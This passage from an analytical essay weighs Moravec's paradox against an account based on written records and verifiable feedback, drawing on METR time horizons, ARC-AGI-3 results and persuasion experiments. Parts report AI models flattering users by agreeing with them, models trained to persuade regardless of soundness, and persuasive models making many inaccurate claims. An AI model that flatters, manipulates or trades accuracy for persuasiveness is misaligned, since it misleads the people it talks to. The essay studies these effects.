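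If written records matter this much, a shortage of them should hurt verbal skills as well. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification* recounts a talk by Jason Wei, an AI researcher at Meta who helped create OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Wei contrasted AI's superhuman performance in competition mathematics with its trouble translating rare languages such as Tlingit, an indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. Translation is a purely textual skill, but there is little Tlingit text to learn from. There are also few people who could check a Tlingit translation, so the example does not show which shortage causes the trouble.

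### Practice and the verifier's law

Imitation gives a model little reason to do better than the people it imitates. Further improvement takes practice, and Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, set out what practice requires. Someone who wanted to forecast the effect of computers on jobs in about 1980, he wrote, should have asked whether a programmer could specify the task as a mechanical procedure. With AI, the question is whether anyone can verify the result. He gave three conditions for the environment in which a model practises:

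- It is resettable, so the model can start a new attempt.
- It is efficient, so the model can make a great many attempts.
- It is rewardable, so an automated process can score each attempt.

Chess meets all three conditions, but a negotiation with a real supplier meets none of them, because the supplier remembers the first offer, each round may take days, and no program can determine whether the deal was good. Where the conditions aren't met, Karpathy thought a skill had to come from imitation, or else from generalisation, which he described as keeping one's fingers crossed that practice on other tasks would carry over.

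This kind of practice became a major stage of training during 2025. Karpathy (2025) wrote that models which had practised on automatically scored puzzles in mathematics and code developed their own problem-solving strategies, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back and forth until they had worked it out. In 2024 he had complained that models could not string together long sequences of problem solving. Models seem able to learn at least part of that ability through practice.

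Wei had published a similar principle in July 2025. His essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, begins with tasks that are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and very little to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how easily someone can check the results, and that AI will solve any solvable task whose results are easy to check. A task is verifiable to the extent that it has five properties:

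1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check corresponds closely to the real quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank several solutions to the same problem.

Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it does people any good would take years. Preparation can sometimes make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests makes a program almost as easy to check. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives two more examples. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a mathematical proof, and a person who doubts that a model's web link is real can click on it.

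Tests also help an agent after training. Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a coding agent in March 2026 to speed up Liquid, Shopify software that many people had been improving since 2005. The agent ran about 120 experiments in two days, and the project's 974 tests could show whether a change had broken anything. The new version processed pages 53% faster. Willison says an agent can act on an instruction as loose as "make it faster" once it has a script that measures speed.

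### Human raters and automatic checks

People can supply the scores too. After pretraining, companies commonly ask raters to compare two answers to the same question, then adjust the model towards the kind of answer raters prefer. A rater with a couple of minutes cannot check every fact, so she relies on what she can see, such as clarity, a confident tone or agreement with her own opinions. This should favour text that pleases people. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported some evidence that it does. They found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one.

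An invented example illustrates how much the human time needed for feedback can vary. Suppose a rater compares two short arguments in two minutes, while an expert needs an hour to review one long task, such as a market analysis. Collecting 3,000 judgements would take 100 hours of the rater's time or 3,000 hours of the expert's, which is about a year and a half of full-time work. An automatic test needs no expert time per attempt, but somebody has to write it first. If that takes ten hours and the test scores 10,000 attempts, each score requires an average of 3.6 seconds of human work.

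Long tasks also produce less specific feedback, a disadvantage that the hourly figures don't include. A single verdict on a week's work covers hundreds of decisions, compared with a few paragraphs for a short argument, and does not show which decisions went wrong.

Written records and feedback explain different periods of progress, which is why models wrote well before they programmed well, even though writing is harder to score than code. In an April 2026 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy contrasted unit tests, which a program passes or fails, with the much less explicit judgement of writing. Pretraining made models fluent, raters made their writing more agreeable to read, and automatic checks later made them useful programmers. Long work that only an expert can judge should improve last, and this is roughly where the agents of late 2026 are weakest.

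Some of the most telling evidence comes from programming, because the age of the skill and the supply of published text are much the same for every part of the job. Tests check whether code works, but not whether anyone would want to maintain it. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, a record of an interview he gave that April, Karpathy (2026) said that agents he had come to trust wrote code that worked but was often bloated, repetitive and brittle. He repeatedly asked a model to simplify a small program for training language models, and it could not. An agent working on MenuGen, his app for illustrating restaurant menus, tried to match customers' payments to their accounts by email address, although people may use one address to pay and another to log in. Karpathy suspected that training included no reward for good taste in code, or not a good enough one. This is one programmer's experience,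 but the evolutionary account gives no reason to expect agents to be better at writing code that works than code that is easy to maintain.

Automatic scoring extends beyond code and mathematics. Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks also includes the time people spend watching videos, which a website can log for millions of visitors. Sales and donations are as easy to count. A company could therefore train a model to persuade by scoring it on these results, without raters, and the score would not depend on whether its arguments were sound.

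### What laboratories choose to train

By April 2026 Karpathy thought that verifiability explained only part of the unevenness. The best models could reorganise a 100,000-line program, but if he said he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, they might advise him to walk. He now thought performance depended on both whether a task was "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. A lab has to choose to collect the data or build the practice environment for a task, and it has most reason to do so where customers will pay, as they do for code.

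Karpathy used chess as his example. OpenAI's models got much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and some people took this as a sign of general progress. Karpathy attributed the improvement to the large amount of chess data that somebody at OpenAI had decided to add to the pretraining text. In a post about the interview, Karpathy (2026) named revenue as the main influence on such decisions, but said he was still not entirely satisfied with the explanation.

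The addition is realistic, but it makes the account harder to refute, because laboratories rarely publish what they train on. For example, a program could score Erdil's password puzzle instantly, so cheap feedback alone should have made it easy for models, yet they kept losing money on it. A defender can reply that no laboratory had bothered to train a model on such puzzles. That may well be true, but a defender could say the same about any failure on a verifiable task.

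### Five cases

Many tasks can't distinguish between the two accounts, because the skills people write about most are often recent ones. The table lists five cases. "Early" and "late" refer to the order in which machines became competent, and the ages are rough.

| Case | Age of the skill | Record in text | Check on success | Evolutionary account | Text-and-feedback account | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
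| Written persuasion | Young: writing is about 5,000 years old | Complete, because the performance is text | Quick opinions from raters | Early | Early | Early: competent essays by about 2022 |
| Speech transcription | Mixed: hearing is ancient, speech is as young as language | Good: many recordings have transcripts | Automatic count of wrong words | Late, if hearing is the hard part | Early | Early: level with professionals on a standard test in 2016 |
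| Using websites | Mixed: the web is about 35 years old, pursuing a goal is ancient | Poor: people seldom record their clicks | Automatic on practice sites, slower on real ones | Early or late, depending on which part counts | Late, then fast once laboratories build practice sites | Late: still a weakness in October 2025 |
| Research mathematics | Young: a few thousand years | Good for results, poor for failed attempts | Automatic for formal proofs, slow for the choice of problem | Early, before conversation | After conversation; proofs before the choice of problems | Proofs of major open problems in 2026, mostly of problems that people chose |
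| Folding laundry | Mostly ancient: eyes and hands | Poor | A glance, but every attempt takes time on a robot | Late | Late | Late: slower than people in 2026 |

The two explanations disagree most clearly about speech transcription. Moravec counted hearing among the hard skills, but in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, Microsoft researchers reported a system that made about as few errors as professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone conversations. Noisy rooms and unfamiliar accents remained harder, but this order still counts against the evolutionary account. Its defenders could say that speech is as recent as language, though the ability to pick out a voice from background noise is surely older.

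The case also shows that the account has to include records other than text. A transcription system learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and an image classifier learns from photographs paired with labels. AI as Normal Technology points out that computer vision used to be a standard illustration of Moravec's paradox, and that people stopped citing it after object recognition improved abruptly around 2012. The evolutionary age of vision was the same as before, but researchers had begun to train neural networks on graphics chips, using large collections of labelled photographs.

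Using websites is harder to interpret. In October 2025 Karpathy still listed computer use among the things agents could not do. When he built MenuGen, he had less trouble writing the code than getting the app online, which meant configuring separate services for hosting, logins and payments. He partly blamed services that expect a person to read the instructions and click. The text-and-feedback account explains the delay straightforwardly, since little text shows what people click on, and an agent can't cancel a thousand real purchases to practise. The evolutionary account could explain either result, depending on whether one counts the task as browsing or as pursuing a goal.

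The two accounts differ on whether machines should master research mathematics before or after conversation. Research mathematics is much younger than language, and talent for it varies enormously, so by Erdil's reasoning machines should have mastered it first. They mastered it about four years after conversation. The text-and-feedback account fits this better, because machines learned conversation from pretraining but needed practice on problems with checkable answers before they could do research. Erdil could fairly object that this compares the world's best mathematicians with ordinary talkers.

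Laundry fits both accounts. Anyone can judge whether a shirt is folded properly, but each attempt occupies a robot, something has to crumple the shirt again afterwards, and no written instructions cover how hard to pull on the sleeve.

### Does the account still deserve Moravec's name?

The part of the argument about written records can reasonably be called Moravec's paradox. People give little thought to how they see or walk, and they seldom write down what everyone can already do. Skills that evolved long ago are therefore likely to be tacit, and tacit skills are hard to program. They are also hard to learn from text, unless performing them consists of producing text. If that is right, the evolutionary account and the account based on written records are partly the same explanation. Evolution made certain skills automatic, and because they are automatic, the written record of them is poor.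 The car-wash mistake is consistent with both accounts.

The argument from feedback has no such link with Moravec. How quickly someone can check a result depends on the task and the tools available, and has little to do with how easy people find the work. Choosing a research direction or reorganising a company is hard for people as well as for machines, so it is not paradoxical that AI is slow to learn these tasks. A thorough set of tests can make a task easier for a machine to learn without changing how old the skill is. In November 2024, Karpathy invoked Moravec to explain why nobody would hire a model. A year later, he explained the unevenness of AI in terms of verifiability and did not mention Moravec.

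Once the weak point of agents is judgement, the remaining difficulty may simply be that nobody finds out quickly whether the work was any good. Calling this Moravec's paradox is misleading, because the name implies that machines lag at what people find easy.

### Prediction and hindsight

AI as Normal Technology argues that Moravec's paradox has no predictive power and mostly reflects what AI researchers find worth working on. A similar objection applies to the text-and-feedback account, especially after Karpathy's addition, which explicitly makes progress depend on what laboratories choose to train. Wei concedes a related problem with the evidence. Most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them, but a benchmark that was hard to verify would have struggled to become popular. Solved benchmarks therefore can't show how well AI does on tasks that nobody could turn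 into benchmarks.

Nevertheless, Wei predicted in July 2025 that AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years. His example was finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller hexagons of equal size. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems of this kind by generating candidate solutions, scoring them automatically and building on the best. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are consistent with the forecast, although AI was already improving quickly at mathematics when he made it. The word "solvable" also makes the forecast hard to refute, since one can always say that a problem AI fails to solve is unsolvable.

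Karpathy's view is even easier to adjust to fit the evidence. In the April 2026 interview he said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that a council of language models could judge even writing. Whether AI fiction became excellent next year or stayed dull, a defender of his view could attribute the result to the judges.

A fair test would rate tasks on how well people have recorded them, how easily anyone can check the results and how much laboratories have trained models on them, before looking at which ones AI masters. Karpathy mentioned a way to separate the effect of easy checking from that of training. He said that the leading laboratories have neglected some valuable tasks with checkable results, though he declined to name any, and that an outside company could train a model on them itself. If such training worked quickly even for skills that evolved long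 ago, it would count heavily against Moravec's evolutionary explanation. That explanation would look much stronger if models kept failing at those skills despite good records and plenty of scored practice.

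## Comparing what is hard for people with what is hard for machines

The evolutionary account and the text-and-feedback account are both proposed explanations for why machines struggle with things that people find easy. It is a separate question whether machines generally struggle with such things or do so only in the cases people like to quote. Until recently, almost everyone argued this question from examples.

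### Four kinds of task

When Narayanan complained in January 2026 that nobody had tested the paradox, he also described the missing test in AI as Normal Technology. Someone would have to take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot one rating against the other. If the paradox is true, the points should slope downwards. Narayanan argued that researchers believe in this slope because they look at only two of the four possible combinations. His examples cover all four:

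| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Measuring the brightness of an image, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs, predicting stock prices |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and these tasks get little attention. Most researchers avoid tasks that are hard for both because progress is so slow. Soccer, which is easier for people than for machines, attracts researchers because people prove that it can be done. Web search is easier for machines, and it attracts investment because it makes people much more productive.

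A small calculation shows how strong the effect could be. A correlation of −1 would mean that human and machine difficulty are exact opposites, +1 that they agree perfectly, and 0 that knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. Suppose there are 100 tasks in each of four groups: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. The correlation is zero, because machines find half the tasks easy whether people find them easy or hard. Now suppose researchers notice every task in the two groups where people and machines differ, but only 10 in each of the others. For yes-or-no ratings, one multiplies the two counts where people and machines agree, subtracts the product of the two counts where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Each total is now 110, so the correlation is (10 × 10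 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110), or about −0.82.

Selective attention to certain tasks can even reverse the correlation between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. Suppose 150 tasks are easy for both, 150 are hard for both, 50 are hard only for people, and 50 are hard only for machines. The true correlation is +0.5, but a researcher who noticed every task in the last two groups and only one in ten of the others would measure about −0.54.

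Selective memory, like research fashion, can make such contrasts seem more common than they are. People remember a program that beats a grandmaster but can't pick up the pieces, and they forget that a computer can add two and three because they expect it to. Psychologists call the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind the availability heuristic. If that is the source of the paradox, human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty, not the reverse of it, and a task that people find easy may be easy or hard for a machine.

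The objection is stronger against Pinker's broad version than against Moravec, who compared only a few kinds of skill. It is also hard to test, because there is no list of all tasks to sample from. Measuring brightness could count as one task or as a thousand, and the correlation between human and machine difficulty would depend on that choice. A proper test needs a defined set of tasks, such as those that employers pay people to do.

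Such a comparison also needs a date, because tasks change groups as machines improve. Narayanan's examples of what is hard for both people and machines included undeciphered ancient scripts and "NP-complete" problems, a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. He wrote that there were strong mathematical reasons to think these problems would always be hard for AI. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted one conjecture behind that expectation, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, but there is still no known method fast enough to make NP-complete problems easy. AFP reported the same month that people using general-purpose AI models had solved dozens of historical ciphers. That is close to deciphering ancient scripts but does not overturn Narayanan's example, since a cipher usually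 hides a known language and an ancient script may record a lost one.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The closest thing to Narayanan's test, at least for software, is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that collected the data for another purpose. The paper reported that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. The models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, and rarely completed those that take more than about four hours.

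METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt does not dominate. METR then fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

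chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p, in the form that METR uses:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours. At a success rate p of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, so 3 = 16 × 0.25<sup>1/β</sup>, which makes β about 0.83. On the same curve, the agent would reach 95% success only on tasks of about 27 minutes, and 99% on tasks of less than four minutes. An employer who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred would find the agent far less useful than its 16-hour horizon suggests. The 99% figure is an extrapolation, since METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would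 take many more very short tasks.

Sixteen hours is also about the limit of what METR can measure with these tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities of new models as harder to measure. The horizons also depend on choices in the analysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%, while METR found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower those of recent models by up to 35%. These corrections matter a great deal for forecasting when AI will do a month's work, but less here, because they mostly rescale the horizons without changing which tasks are hard.

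A more serious worry is that time is not the same as difficulty. Copying out a telephone directory takes weeks but is easy. METR deals with this partly by excluding work that splits into independent pieces, so that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. People also fail more often at METR's longer tasks. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that METR's human testers completed nearly all of the four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour ones. That failure rate exaggerates how hard the tasks were, because some testers lacked the right expertise or got bored, and METR's payment scheme encouraged them to give up early. Still, for this kind of work, the time a task takes people seems a fair, if rough, measure of how hard it is for them.

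### Software tasks show no general inversion

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian examined how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for machines. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with item-response theory, a method familiar from standardised school tests. It estimates every candidate's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR had assumed that machine difficulty rises by the same amount every time human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting.

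Tasks that took people longer were also harder for machines over most of the range, from about a second to 30 hours, but difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Models do best on the tasks that take an engineer the least time. If people and machines found opposite things hard, models would do best on tasks that take an engineer a day and worst on those that take a minute. Nguyen and Fithian's curve could level off but could not turn downwards, so a general inversion would have made it flat from end to end. It is flat only between 2 and 30 minutes, where a mild inversion could be hidden.

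One proposed standard is that human time should explain at least half of the variation in machine difficulty, which for a straight line means a correlation of about +0.7. METR's tasks do well by this standard overall. The true relationship may be even closer, because the human times are noisy. METR estimates that a single person's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

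Individual tasks can still fall far from the trend. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore reliably complete one task and consistently fail another that takes people a similar amount of time.

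Models also sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy, which affects their measured horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR calculated that if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the fitted curve would have been steeper. Its 80% horizon would have nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon would have fallen to 9 hours. People cite failures like these as examples of Moravec's paradox, but they are too infrequent to reverse the trend.

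METR's results fit poorly with Karpathy's version of the paradox, because the long sequences in its tasks that are hard for models are also hard for people. Even for a model that can write a function but not finish a project, the order of difficulty of software tasks is much the same as for a human programmer.

But METR's collection also has a selection problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how METR rates its tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness" found in real work. The average task has 3.2 of them, and none has more than 8. The tasks have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context, and nearly all of them involve software. The collection mostly lacks the kind of menial office jobs Karpathy had in mind. Including them might weaken the positive correlation considerably.

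### Differences between kinds of work

Human and machine difficulty can be positively correlated within software but negatively correlated across different kinds of work. Suppose someone rates three chess problems 6, 7 and 8 for human difficulty and 1, 2 and 3 for machine difficulty, and rates three laundry tasks 1, 2 and 3 for people and 6, 7 and 8 for machines. The correlation is +1 within chess and +1 within laundry, but about −0.81 across all six tasks. In 1988, Moravec compared different kinds of work, setting intelligence tests and checkers against perception and mobility, rather than easy games of checkers against hard ones, so METR's results don't contradict his claim.

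Epoch AI used chess to show how much a time horizon depends on the kind of task. Besiroglu had estimated what an analysis like METR's would have found for chess instead of software. Programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, and modern ones would have horizons of decades. Epoch AI conceded that the conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, and nobody knows how well a person would play after thinking about a move for ten years. But the example doesn't need exact figures, because a program with a one-day horizon at chess could not have done even a minute of any other kind of work.

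Horizons differ even among tasks on a computer. In 2025 the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people about an hour. OSWorld tests simpler tasks, such as changing a setting or editing a file, which typically took people less than two minutes. People scored about 73% on it, and the best AI system scored only 42.5%. This gap looked like an inversion, with models struggling at tasks that are easy for people, but it has since narrowed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 72.6% on the newer OSWorld 2.0, although scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

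Nguyen and Fithian cite two attempts to apply the method outside software, and both suggest that the relationship between human time and AI success is weak there. In 2025 METR found little correlation between the two in understanding videos. In April 2026 Matthias Mertens and colleagues reported that human time was a poor predictor of AI success on a broad range of labour-market tasks. Their study comes closest to sampling a defined population, and a weak relationship is what one would expect from the argument from memorable examples. A weak relationship does not support the popular claim that whatever is easy for people is hard for AI.

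Some tasks seem easy for people and hard for models because the model is being compared with the wrong person. Most emails take well under an hour to write, so Epoch AI asked why models with one-hour horizons had not taken over email. One message offered its recipient a job, but a model would have no information about whether he wanted it or when he was free to talk. Another followed up on a conversation that was not in the model's input. A stranger hired to write these emails would have had the same trouble, however well they wrote. METR accordingly compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelancer, rather than an experienced colleague, could do in two hours. Much "menial" office work is easy only for people who already know the office, so a model may fail at it more because it lacks information than because it is bad at simple tasks.

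### Tests designed to be easy for people

Some researchers look for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. The best-known collection is ARC-AGI, a series of abstract visual puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019. Its organisers design every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", in the words of *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Because they choose the tasks this way, a low score shows only that such tasks exist, not that human and machine difficulty are opposites in general. The length of time the tasks stay hard for machines is more informative.

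ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions at each step, with no rules and no stated goal. It has to experiment to find out what the cells represent and how to win. The games require only the core knowledge that Luo and colleagues thought models lacked, and people can solve all of them.

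*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a scoring rule that heavily penalises extra actions. For each level, the organisers divide the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the agent took, and square the result. An agent that completes a level in twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A very low total can therefore reflect wasted moves as well as failure to complete levels.

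The best model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test appeared, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Sol's successor, Astra, scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also rose quickly, from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

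Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the near-perfect score to the surrounding software. This has some support, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 in July. But even with the standard software, Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. The extra software supplied memory. A person playing a game remembers what she has tried, whereas a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work it out again from its notes. That handicap accounted for part of the gap between people and machines on this test.

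In about six months, machines went from almost nothing to better than the typical tester on tasks that rely on some of the oldest human abilities. The evolutionary account gives no reason to expect such speed, but the text-and-feedback account explains it somewhat better. No written record could have covered unfamiliar games, but a program can restart a game and score it automatically, so any laboratory could have its models practise on similar ones.

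By the spring of 2026, short written puzzles that models get wrong were also becoming rare. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) notes that the best models had come close to the average human score on SimpleBench, a set of questions that test common sense. GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one question from an old collection of school mathematics problems, but people get that question wrong too.

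Models had more trouble with pictures. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI's researchers laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then gave AI models photographs of them and the instruction manual. The models had to say in which step each part first appeared, and the best scored around 40%. Epoch AI had no proper human baseline, though informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. The models had to match photographed parts with line drawings, which required no long plan or knowledge of a particular workplace. This is much closer to the difficulty Moravec described in 1988 than to the one Karpathy described in 2024.

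## Experiments that separate speaking from acting

When a model argues well about immigration but fails to sort furniture parts, the two tasks differ in too many ways to tell why. Controlled experiments can tell us more. In one kind, a model and a person try to persuade the same sort of listener, and researchers compare how persuasive each is. In another, the model has to choose moves but everything stays in writing, so a camera, robot arm or web browser can't explain the result.

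### Debates and quizzes

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people for short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. A website randomly assigned each participant a topic, a side, and either a human opponent or GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Half of the human opponents and half of the GPT-4 opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

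When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's view were 81.2% higher than with an uninformed human opponent. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two in 64.4% of the cases where they differed (1.812/2.812). Without the details, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference small enough to be chance. The original paper concluded that the details had made GPT-4 more persuasive. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that conclusion in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The P value for the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the details is 0.07, not 0.04, so the trial doesn't show that the details helped.

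GPT-4 was competitive with ordinary human debaters even though it wrote less than they did. It had been instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage.

The human debaters had little reason to try hard, however. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid their human persuaders for success. They gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with a persuader who argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. The persuader was either one of 354 people or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a person. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for the wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%) than for the right one (88.6% against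 85.1%). A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not significantly outperform people overall.

Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, leaving roughly four by the tenth. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once a quiz taker had confidently rejected one of these arguments, later compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Compliance with human persuaders hardly fell in the same situation.

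*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the results of such comparisons vary widely and that context explains much of the variation. Neither trial gives a general figure for how much more persuasive language models are than people.

### What makes a model persuasive

A much larger British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), looked for the source of the effect. It had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults, who then rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. The table shows how many points various changes added to the persuasive effect.

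| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies, for open models | 2.3 |
| The same addition for commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
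| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The difference in post-training between the two versions of GPT-4o mattered more than a hundredfold increase in model size would have, which the study estimated would add 3.2 points. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* had already found that increasing model size brings smaller and smaller gains when a model tries to persuade with one short written message.

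The model that picked replies had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a listener's opinion would move. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and this model chose one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Training the open models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no measurable effect.

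These results fit the text-and-feedback account well. Each score requires a conversation of about nine minutes and a rating, so researchers can collect tens of thousands of scores and select for what works. The evolutionary account is compatible with later training mattering more than model size, but doesn't predict it.

The most persuasive models also made the most factual claims. The number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models trained by commercial developers. But the claims became less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

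### Slowing the model down

Facts might accompany persuasion without causing it. The same group tested this directly in experiments run from October 2025 to May 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with increasingly skilled people. All the models had instructions to persuade by providing information. The figures are differences in how far the listener's opinion moved, on the same kind of 100-point scale.

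| Human persuaders | Lead of the AI models in points |
|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best persuader could win £1,000. Most of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After coaching, their results improved by one point, which could be chance.

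The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, it doesn't prove that the drop in claims alone eliminated the lead. However, in a statistical model that included both the number of claims and the number of words, the number of claims was the better predictor of persuasion.

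A slowed-down model still tied with some of the best debaters in the world, which takes verbal skill. But its lead over them at full speed came from producing more, much as a computer's lead over William Shanks at calculating digits of pi came from speed. That lead is weak evidence about whether argument is an easy skill or one that evolved recently.

The human results fit poorly with the evolutionary account. By Erdil's reasoning, a skill should be hard for machines to match if the best people are only slightly better at it than everyone else. The elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the random laypeople by 4.7. That gap is much smaller than the one between a chess champion and a beginner, yet the models surpassed both groups. Erdil could answer that 15 minutes with a stranger gives talented debaters little chance to show their skill.

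### From opinions to signatures

Getting people to act is harder than getting them to change a rating on a screen. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in all, in which AI models talked to participants about eight real petitions. Participants could then sign with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

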